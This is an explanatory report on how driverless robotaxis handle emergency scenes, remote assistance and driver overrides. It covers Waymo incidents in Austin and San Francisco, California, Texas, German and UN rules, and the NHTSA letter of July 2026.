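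The other blockage that night lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos stood in line at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police officers tried for several minutes to send the cars south with hand signals, but the cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

The traffic light went through several cycles in that time, so the cars presumably had a green light at some point and still did not go. A rule that ranked red lights above police officers therefore can't fully explain this, though such ranking does seem to be part of the wider problem. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the council that his department had seen automated vehicles have trouble with people directing traffic since July 2023, and that the vehicles complied more with signals than with officers.

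Austin also expects companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) away from a major emergency. Patterson said the exclusion zone that night was significantly smaller, and city staff said it was not set up quickly. Area shrinks with the square of the radius, so a zone with half the expected radius covers only a quarter of the expected area.

Waymo said it had given officials a confidential account of the event, including what it learned and how it plans to improve its emergency procedures. Because the account is confidential, outsiders can't check whether the company has fixed the response to hand signals.

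Moving can also cause trouble. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and became stuck when the hose filled with water. A car that tried to clear every emergency scene on its own would probably cause more incidents like this, so it needs directions from the crews about where to go.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped before the dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

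Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But as the outage continued, so many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog formed, and some waited at junctions for an answer.

A queue like this can grow quickly. If 70 remote assistants can each answer one request a minute and 100 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting. Asking for help is a cautious choice when one car can't resolve a situation, but it works badly when the same event makes hundreds of cars ask at once.

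City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so each car made about two long stops on average. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

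The telephone line for emergency crews failed at the same time. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's executives himself. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, said that responders had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. SFCTA's summary attributes at least two of the 63 retrievals to first responders. Waymo or its contractors may have handled most of the others, but diverting even two crews can matter on such a night.

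Waymo did not cancel trips already under way, because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. Across the fleet, this goal conflicted with the city's, because completing each trip kept more cars on streets the city wanted to clear. The company later suspended the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

Waymo said it was giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions with less delay. It also told the city that it had given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first. These changes should shorten the queue in another blackout. But an earthquake might disrupt the cars in some other way, and Waymo declined to tell the city when it would have more capacity to respond.

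The cars also obstructed each other. Stanford CIS, the centre that published the essay on stopping in live lanes, notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Remote staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to find the right order. A fleet therefore needs a fleet-wide emergency plan, including a rule for when to leave the streets before a jam forms.

### What it takes to obey an officer

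To obey an officer who waves it through a red light, a car must detect a person, determine whether that person may direct traffic, and interpret the gesture or words. It must then prioritize the instruction over the traffic signal and lane markings, and show the officer that it has recognized the instruction. A failure at any stage can leave the car stopped at the light.

Researchers have made the most measurable progress on recognising gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. A car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable if the car has already slowed down for the scene. But the test used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions, and smoke, bad weather or a fire engine in front of the officer could reduce accuracy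 considerably. Tandon and colleagues also report that models combining images with language still struggle with pedestrians' moving gestures.

The car responds correctly only if all five stages work. If each stage succeeded 97 per cent of the time and failures were independent, the car would respond correctly in about 86 per cent of cases.

Repeating the gesture should help if the errors are random. If a car has a 3 per cent chance of missing each signal, and each miss is independent, it would miss three in a row about once in 37,000 attempts. In Austin, however, several cars failed to respond for several minutes, which suggests a systematic fault that more waving could not overcome, such as training data that lacked the gestures used or software that waits for remote approval.

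Speech allows more precise instructions, such as "back up and turn left behind the fire engine". Researchers have built datasets that link spoken-style instructions to street scenes, and models that use such instructions to plan a path. Tandon and colleagues caution that these models mostly assume the instruction is valid and unambiguous, and that they were tested in simulated or restricted settings.

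Once a car has recognized an officer's instruction, it has to rank its goals differently. In a rulebook, designers could place the instruction above signals, lane markings and the passenger's schedule but below avoiding collisions. The car would then cross a red light when told to, but still brake for a cyclist the officer had not seen. The new ranking should apply only until the car has passed that junction.

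Confirmation from the vehicle matters because there is no driver for an officer to make eye contact with. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car that had no headlights on. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. A sign on the car could have shown whether its software had registered the stop as over. In Austin, a message such as "instruction not understood, call support" could have saved firefighters several minutes of waving.

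### Impostors and officers who disagree

How sure a car should be that the person directing it is genuine depends on the instruction. Let p be the probability that the person has authority. Obeying is better when

p / (1 − p) > harm of obeying an impostor / harm of ignoring a real officer

If obeying an impostor would be nine times as bad as ignoring a real officer, the car should obey only when p is above 90 per cent. If it would be a quarter as bad, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A request to turn into an empty side street should therefore need much less proof than a request to drive through a red light.

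The car can reduce the harm from obeying an impostor as well as improve its estimate of p, the probability that the person is genuine. Crossing on red is less dangerous, even when an impostor directs it, if the car can see that the junction is clear in every direction. A police car, cones or other drivers obeying the same gestures would raise p. A request to stop deserves more suspicion when the car is carrying a passenger and there is no other sign of an emergency, since attackers already trap robotaxis by standing in front of them.

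Two genuine officers may also give opposite signals, such as when a firefighter waves a car forward while a police officer further on raises a palm. The car can sometimes follow both instructions, in this case by moving up to the police officer and stopping there. If no movement would satisfy both, the car should stay clear of the crews if it can, show that it has received conflicting signals, and connect the officers to a remote employee. Always ranking police above firefighters, or the reverse, would be a poor substitute, because someone from either service could have the better view of the next ambulance.

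### Gestures, telephone calls and electronic orders

Emergency crews have three ways to reach a robotaxi, and each suits a different part of the problem.

| | Gesture at the scene | Telephone or voice link | Electronic order to avoid an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The vehicles in view | A remote employee | The company, for its whole fleet |
| Speed | Under a second to recognise in a controlled test | Up to 30 seconds for an answer under California law, plus time to explain | Up to two minutes for the company to instruct its fleet under California law |
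| Proof of authority | Uniform, equipment, surroundings | Conversation and camera images | Arrangements made in advance |
| Best use | Moving a car that is in the way now | Moving a car that has not understood | Keeping more cars from arriving |
| Main weakness | Poor visibility, unfamiliar gestures | Long queues when many cars need help | No directions for a car that is boxed in |

An electronic order might have prevented the Nueces Street blockage. If dispatchers had sent one at 2:02 am, four minutes after the first call, a company meeting California's deadline would have told its cars by 2:04 to stay away, about two minutes before the Waymo stopped. The order would also have cancelled the pickup, leaving the rider to walk out of the area. That seems acceptable during a shooting, but it is a reason to keep the zone no larger than the emergency requires and to lift it as soon as the emergency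 allows.

Zones, gestures and the telephone line can't replace one another. A dispatcher can't draw a zone before knowing where the emergency is, a car inside the zone may still need an officer to direct it out, and if the car misreads the officer's gestures, somebody needs to answer the telephone. Gestures are especially valuable in a large disaster because they need no staff and no network. The blackout overloaded the telephone line just when the cars were having the most trouble.

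### The rules in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) added section 38751 to the state's Vehicle Code. The section took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. These companies must keep a free telephone line on which a remote human operator answers emergency officials within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also have a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to an operator within 30 seconds.

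The operator must be able to "immobilize" the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. This requirement would lose much of its purpose if one of these abilities were enough, since an operator who could only immobilize a car couldn't clear the way for an ambulance behind it, but the word "or" might let a company argue for that reading. If a vehicle has controls that let a person on board move it, the company must also give police and firefighters access to them and provide training. Heavy trucks are exempt from the requirements for voice devices and access to the controls.

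For electronic orders, which the law calls emergency geofencing messages, an official identifies an area and an initial duration. Within two minutes, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area", but the section sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which cars inside must exit, no others may enter, and violations may lead to the restriction or suspension of a company's permit. However, California DMV says in its statement of reasons that it aligned the definition of the area with the statute after commenters objected that its draft went further. The state should also collect the time when the last car leaves, because that is the useful measure for a fire crew.

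The law does not specify whether an electronic order or an officer at the scene takes priority. If the order is for a car to leave an area but an officer holds up a hand to stop it, the car should obey the officer, who can see what is in the road. The company could then tell the dispatcher that the car is still in the area.

California also lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, but the section that creates the notice sets no fine. Inside Global Tech notes that state rules on vehicle design, such as the voice device requirement, could conflict with the federal regulator's powers, so some of them may face a legal challenge.

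Texas relies more on authorisation and planning. A 2017 law bars its cities from regulating automated vehicles, and Senate Bill 2807 of 2025 lets the state's Department of Motor Vehicles authorise commercial services and suspend or revoke that authorisation. The Texas Tribune reports that from the end of May 2026, companies must have this authorisation before their cars carry passengers. They must certify that their cars can comply with traffic law and submit a plan for how emergency responders should interact with the vehicles.

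A plan helps only if crews can use it under pressure. Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, told the Los Angeles Times that a firefighter with four minutes to respond will not look up a vehicle's company and model. He wants one standard way to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact its remote staff. When each company has its own plan, crews have more to learn every time another robotaxi service arrives. California's deadlines are easier to enforce and put more of the work on the companies, but a company can answer a call within 30 seconds and still fail to get the car moving.

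### The federal letter of July 2026

The federal regulator, NHTSA, took up the problem after a closed-door meeting with police and emergency crews, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Is Sick Of Self-Driving Cars Getting In The Way*. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless systems in a letter that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter named no companies and gave no count of incidents, so it does not show how common such failures are.

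Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called the inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, the term means that a design is inadequate even if the system works as designed, as with the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian. Morrison said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", which may make it harder for a company to excuse a failure as a freak event. He asked developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings the agency would schedule by the end of the month. He warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns.

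The letter set no technical standard or deadline for a fix and did not order a recall. Earlier recalls, including the Cruise recall of 2023, dealt with narrower faults. Waymo recalled software in December 2025 because its cars had failed to stop for school buses. The following month, a Waymo illegally passed another school bus in Austin. A remote assistant had wrongly told the car it could proceed, according to a preliminary finding by federal crash investigators reported by the Texas Tribune. A software recall may therefore not address mistakes by staff.

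In *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the release that accompanied the letter, NHTSA said it had begun drafting its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017 and had started work on national performance standards. Later in July, it announced that it was speeding up those standards, according to Tsipursky (2026) in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*. He argues that the standards should include tests of situations in which ordinary traffic rules conflict with emergency directions, and that companies should demonstrate what their vehicles do when confidence drops.

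Recreating the Austin junction at night, with smoke and flashing lights, would make a good test. An officer could stand in front of a line of robotaxis and wave them through a red signal while an ambulance waits behind them. The examiner would measure how long the last car takes to clear the road, then repeat the test with an impostor, with two officers giving conflicting signals, and with no connection to remote staff.

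## How much authority should a remote operator have?

When a robotaxi misreads a police officer's gestures, a remote employee may have to get it moving. The employee could steer the car herself, or suggest a path and let the car drive itself. Companies differ on whether to use remote driving.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff give only information and advice, and that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks from a distance. Waymo, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility also said their remote staff do not drive. Tesla said its staff can drive remotely as a last resort.

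### What happens when a car asks for help

A Waymo car normally starts the exchange by sending a question to a pool of agents when it meets something ambiguous. Software assigns an agent certified for that type of question. The agent studies the scene and answers, the car decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to the pool. According to Waymo's letter, the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

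Waymo's remote agents respond when a car requests help rather than watching for trouble, so a small staff can support a large fleet. But if a car's software misinterprets a scene and doesn't detect the error, the error won't prompt a request. Collisions are an exception because they trigger an alert.

Remote driving differs from this at almost every step:

| Step | Remote assistance | Remote driving at Tesla |
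|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | Usually the vehicle, with a question | The vehicle or a rider asks for help; staff take control only after other measures fail |
| What the employee receives | Camera images and sensor data; at Zoox, also the car's intended actions | Video, audio and vehicle data |
| What the employee may do | Answer a question, approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Control the car directly, at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) |
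| Who carries it out | The ADS, which may delay or reject the suggestion | The employee, within limits that the software enforces |

The information employees receive limits what they can judge. Motional's assistance staff see images from outside the car but cannot see or hear what happens in the cabin. They could help the car around a badly placed barrier, but they would not know if a passenger had collapsed.

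According to Tesla's letter of 26 March, staff can first advise the car, change its path, restart its systems or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If none of this works, an employee can take direct control, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less. Tesla says this saves waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach the car and move it. That helps when a stranded car is blocking an ambulance.

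In a February filing with California's utilities commission, Tesla argued that its combination of drivers in the cars and US-based remote operators was more reliable than Waymo's driverless service, according to Electrek's *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*. This is weak evidence for remote driving, because a person in the driver's seat can move a stuck car without remote help.

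Waymo also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Such a narrow power seems easy to justify, since the alternative is to leave a stopped car in the path of fast traffic.

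### Why the delay matters

A remote operator sees the road after a delay, and her commands take time to reach the car. If each transmission takes 0.25 seconds and she needs one second to react, a car travelling at 50 km/h will cover about 21 metres after a child steps into the road before it starts to brake. The car's own software doesn't have to wait for the network, so a remote operator may be useful for choosing a route but not for a last-moment evasion.

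Lower speeds reduce the problem. In the same 1.5 seconds, a car covers about 7 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph and just over 1 metre at 2 mph. Seven metres is still too far if someone is standing close to the bumper. In its letter, Tesla lists limits on speed and acceleration, and checks of the connection and the vehicle's condition, but does not mention whether the car would brake by itself for a pedestrian while an employee was driving.

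*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, compares the companies' answers. The delays below are the companies' own figures for how long a signal takes to travel one way, in milliseconds (thousandths of a second).

| Company | Where remote staff work | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 from the US centres and 250 from abroad |
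| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 from car to employee; 80 in the other direction |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

Markey's staff cite a 2019 study as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous delay for remote assistance, but they still criticise Waymo for the longer delay to its staff in the Philippines.

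That criticism seems overstated. Working from the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to a signal's round trip, but reading and answering the question takes several seconds wherever the agent is. The greater danger is that the scene changes while the agent is thinking. A pedestrian can walk about 7 metres in five seconds, so the car has to check a suggested path against current road conditions when the answer arrives. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it, then rejoined the road once the way was clear.

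Accuracy probably matters more than a fraction of a second's delay. Waymo grades its agents on correctness and handling time and retrains them every six months. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide. But the letter gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how often an agent gives a car the wrong answer.

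### Rules that let the vehicle refuse

All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. German law requires this. The road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), places a driverless vehicle under a "technical supervision", a natural person who can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

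The rules on autonomous vehicles, which took effect in 2021, set out a procedure for conflicts with traffic law. It would apply to the car stuck behind a delivery truck if the truck showed no sign of leaving and the car could continue only by illegally crossing the solid line:

1. The car puts itself into a minimal risk condition, stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on.
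2. It proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor must approve a manoeuvre if the data allow her to judge it and it would not endanger road safety.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre.

The software can identify crossing the line as an option, but a person decides whether the situation justifies it. Nobody has to decide in advance how many seconds of delay would justify each second over the line. However, the vehicle must wait for an answer, and a supervisor must be free to give one.

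The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre herself, which the vehicle must check. If the manoeuvre would endanger other people in traffic or bystanders, the vehicle must not perform it and must seek a minimal risk condition instead, and the supervisor cannot override this. She and the passengers can deactivate the autonomous driving function at any time, but that also makes the vehicle stop. In effect, the supervisor and the vehicle can each stop the trip, but an unusual manoeuvre must both have the supervisor's approval and pass the vehicle's check.

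This division is sensible when stopping is safe. It works less well when the car is blocking a fire engine and has misclassified a drifting plastic bag as a person. The supervisor can see the mistake, but the act gives her no way to overrule the car's check. Somebody at the scene would have to move the car.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation, as originally adopted, gave the "remote intervention operator" a similar role. Operators could ask the vehicle to stop, change its itinerary or stopping points, and confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS had proposed while the vehicle was stationary. After an emergency stop, they could ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. They could do these things only when it was safe, and the definition stated that the operator "shall not drive" the vehicle.

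Tesla's direct control would not fit that definition. Waymo's tool for reaching the shoulder is within the speed limit, but it would fit only if the ADS is still driving when an employee prompts each movement. Germany's Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport dealt with remote driving separately, in its 2024 draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation*.

### The school bus in Austin

A vehicle that can refuse advice may still follow bad advice. On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 am, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

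This preliminary account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The federal accident investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop, including one that followed the Waymo.

Markey's staff argue that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances about dangerous advice. They ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the information. The overseas staffing they criticise can't explain this case, since the agent was in Michigan. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, and an image half a second old would probably have shown them too.

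A more basic difficulty is that the car asked the operator for a fact. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, and Waymo promises in its letter that its cars will reject unsafe paths. But here the path may well have been clear. It was wrong to proceed because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was what the car had asked about. The German test might not have caught the mistake either, because it concerns danger to people, and a car that detected no child in the road could have found no danger.

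The car could still treat the answer as evidence instead of as permission. In an invented example, its cameras put the probability of active signals at 60 per cent, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, a 3 per cent risk that the bus is active is enough for the car to stay where it is. If the probability based on the cameras had been 95 per cent before the agent answered, it would still be 28 per cent afterwards.

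The car could then ask a second agent. In the first example, another "No" would reduce the probability to less than 0.1 per cent, provided that the two agents make mistakes independently. They might not if both are looking at the same unclear image. The car can obey a "Yes" without a second opinion, since doing so only delays it.

The wider record suggests that remote staff are not the whole problem. Waymo's cars had improperly passed school buses in Austin at least two dozen times by late January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the incidents had caused a collision, and that it was confident its cars did better than human drivers. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the software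 recall of December 2025 had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In these accounts, neither Waymo nor NHTSA says how many of the cars had contacted a remote agent first.

### Too many questions, or no connection

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often cars need answers, which all seven companies declined to tell the senator. Waymo's other figures give only a loose upper limit on that rate. Its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 8,400 an hour, or about one for every 3 miles driven, though the real rate may be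 far lower.

An average also doesn't show demand in the busiest hour. Requests that arrive independently are easy to staff for, but in the San Francisco blackout hundreds of cars requested the same kind of help at once. Agents certified for one kind of request can't necessarily help with another, so fewer than 70 may be able to answer.

Zoox says it monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars is the most dependable of these measures in a citywide emergency, when every centre may be busy. A company could also use one answer for many cars. If an agent confirms that the traffic lights at a junction are out, the next ten cars to arrive can use that answer instead of contacting an agent. But a wrong answer would then affect all of them, so a company should share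 only answers that each car can check, and let them expire quickly.

If the connection fails altogether, the car has to act without remote help. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora says a truck that gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. German law requires the vehicle to seek a minimal risk condition if its radio link breaks or somebody gains unauthorised access to it. Markey's staff take such stops as a sign that the vehicles depend on remote help. That is partly fair, but even a vehicle that can drive well without a link may have good reason to end the trip, since nobody could correct it or speak to a sick passenger.

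The German rule makes sense for a single car with a broken antenna. But if a mobile network fails across a city, the rule makes every car that relies on that network stop at about the same time. "As safe a place as possible" should then include a place where the car does not block the street, even if it takes a few more minutes to reach. A remotely driven car, however, must detect the lost connection and brake at once, because the person steering it can no longer see the road.

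### An operator with an employer

Remote agents work for the company or its contractor, and a stationary robotaxi earns no money. Waymo measures how long agents take, and Motional records the time needed to connect and resolve a request. Tracking these times is legitimate, since a slow answer can leave a car blocking a lane, but it also gives an agent who is unsure about a school bus a reason to answer quickly instead of looking again.

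Companies have reasons to be cautious too. Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. Its support staff have also refused to direct cars away from attackers when someone was standing nearby, so commercial pressure does not always lead staff to move a car. How well a penalty works depends on which mistakes the company notices. The bus in Austin carried cameras that record passing vehicles, but few other road users can document that a car went ahead when it should have waited.

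Germany places some of the responsibility on the supervisor personally. A 2026 research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, lists the technical supervisor as a newly liable party. Personal liability should discourage careless approvals, but it could also make a supervisor refuse a reasonable manoeuvre, because refusing may leave a street blocked but is unlikely to lead to a claim against her. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's duties, so a company cannot shift all the responsibility onto an employee.

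The German act also requires the keeper to store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including the commands sent to the vehicle and the delay on the link. People with a legal claim from an accident can demand the data they need to pursue it. In the United States, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance. His office has called for a federal investigation, and he says he is working on legislation.

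A useful law would require companies to report how often remote operators wrongly tell a car to go and how often they wrongly tell it to wait, with an independent auditor checking a random sample of recorded answers. Counting only the first kind of error would reward operators for leaving cars in the road, and counting only response times would reward them for telling cars to go too readily.

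## When may a vehicle resist a driver who takes the controls?

At most companies, an employee in a remote centre can only send suggestions to a car, and its software may reject them. A person in the driving seat, however, can turn the wheel or press a pedal, and the software has a fraction of a second to respond.

Two crashes of Waymo test cars in California in 2018 show why a vehicle's response to driver input matters. In June, according to The Information, a test driver dozed off on a motorway and touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated driving. With nobody steering, the car hit the median. In October, another test driver took over because a car was moving into his lane. He steered right and hit a motorcyclist passing on that side. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, wrote that simulations showed the software would have avoided the collision. That conclusion is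 plausible because the car's sensors also covered the side where the driver was not looking, although Waymo had an interest in reaching it.

In a car that offers only driver assistance, the software has little justification for resisting the driver. *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) defines a driver override as any use of the brakes, transmission, accelerator or steering to intervene temporarily in the assistance. The system must never limit the driver's ability to do this. She is responsible for the driving throughout and should already be watching the road. The question is harder for a Level 3 car because its fallback user may have spent the last half hour watching a film. If she suddenly turns the wheel, she may have noticed something the sensors missed, or she may have just woken up and misread the situation.

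### Telling an override from a knock

A torque sensor in the steering column measures how hard someone turns the wheel. Sensors in the rim can detect a grip, and a cabin camera can estimate where the person is looking. The software needs several of these signals because each can be misleading on its own, as the hypothetical cases below show. Torque is given in newton metres (Nm).

| Event | Torque and duration | Hands on the wheel | Gaze | Sensible response |
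|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knee knocks the wheel | 4 Nm for 0.1 s | None | Phone | Keep driving |
| A sleeping driver slumps onto the wheel | 5 Nm for 3 s | None | Eyes closed | Hold the lane, sound an alarm, prepare to stop |
| A driver swerves round a fallen ladder | 6 Nm for 0.4 s | Both | Road | Yield at once |
| A driver wakes with a start and grabs the wheel | 6 Nm for 0.4 s | Both | Not yet on the road | Keep steering until she looks up |

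If the software yielded to any torque above 3 Nm that lasted 0.3 seconds, it would ignore the knee but give way in the other three cases. Raising the threshold to 7 Nm would stop the sleeper from steering the car, but the driver avoiding the ladder would then have to turn the wheel against more resistance. A better design varies the threshold, requiring less force from a driver with hands on the wheel and eyes on the road than from one who shows neither sign of attention.

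### Why a sudden handover is dangerous

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) into a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the system lets go at the start of the bend and nobody steers, the car goes straight on and leaves its intended path by roughly

d = (speed × time)² / (2 × radius)

That is about 0.8 metres after one second and 3.1 metres after two. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after just over a second.

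A handover can also go wrong when somebody is steering. If a driver pulls against a wheel the system is holding and the system suddenly releases it, the full force of her pull turns the wheel, and the car may swerve much further than she intended. Releasing the wheel gradually prevents this but delays a swerve she may urgently need. A driver who brakes may also assume that the car is still steering when it has stopped.

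These dangers give an automated driving system (ADS) a reason to delay giving up control even when the person clearly wants it. Simmons & Simmons reproduce a table of automation levels in which a Level 5 system may delay a disengagement that a user requests. The system disengages only after it reaches a minimal risk condition or once a driver is performing the driving task.

People vary widely in how quickly they can take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph (113 km/h) with no emergency ahead. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, and those who had been busy with another task were usually slower. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies and found that people responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they had been using a handheld device.

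Drivers who respond quickly can still respond poorly. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned 32 simulator drivers five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. With five seconds' warning, drivers decided sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in another simulator needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A driver may therefore be holding the wheel well before she is driving normally.

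None of these simulator drivers faced real danger, and people in an experiment expect something to happen. Drivers who have used a reliable system for months may be slower than the studies suggest. The results support giving a fallback user plenty of warning whenever possible. They are also some reason to design the software to treat a violent movement of the wheel as a possible mistake in the first second or two after she looks up, although she may be reacting to a real hazard.

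### What UN Regulation 157 allows

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. According to the introduction published by Lexploria, the original version applied only to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Later amendments raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

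The regulation treats the driver's controls differently:

| Driver's input | Effect on the system |
|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the system's steering once the force and duration pass a threshold, which varies with signs that the driver is attentive |
| Braking | Overrides the system's speed control if it slows the car more than the system is doing, or holds the car at a standstill |
| Accelerating | May override the system's speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements |

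It is reasonable to give braking more authority than accelerating, since pressing the brake by mistake usually does less harm. Pressing either pedal beyond a threshold also triggers a takeover request, but it switches the system off only if the driver is holding the wheel. Under this rule, when the sleeping Waymo driver pressed the accelerator, the car would have issued a takeover request and kept steering.

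The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input on any control if it detects that the input is creating an imminent collision risk. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. A car that could suppress steering input might have held its lane when the other Waymo driver steered towards the motorcyclist.

This power is narrow. The car may block a swerve into a lorry, but not a detour that the software calculates to be slow, or a move across a solid line to get round a fallen tree. The clause also allows the car to suppress the driver's input but doesn't require it to, so a manufacturer can comply with a system that always yields to the driver.

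Suppressing the driver's steering can cause a crash when she has seen a hazard that the car has missed. Suppose she steers right to avoid a ladder in her lane, and the car detects a motorcyclist on the right but not the ladder. Blocking the swerve protects the motorcyclist, but the car then drives into the ladder. It would be safer for the software to treat her steering as evidence of an obstacle ahead and brake hard while staying in the lane. Hard braking could cause a rear-end collision, so the car must also check the traffic behind it.

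When the system needs the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping the car, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took longer than that to take over, but under the regulation, if the driver responds too slowly, the system keeps steering and brings the car to a controlled stop.

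### The UN rules of 2026

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 cover many more kinds of vehicle. Work related to them suggests that a vehicle could resist more strongly by disconnecting the manual controls while it drives itself. It would then not have to decide whether each movement of the wheel is deliberate. Inside Global Tech (2026), an overview written before the vote, gives disabling the manual controls as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse.

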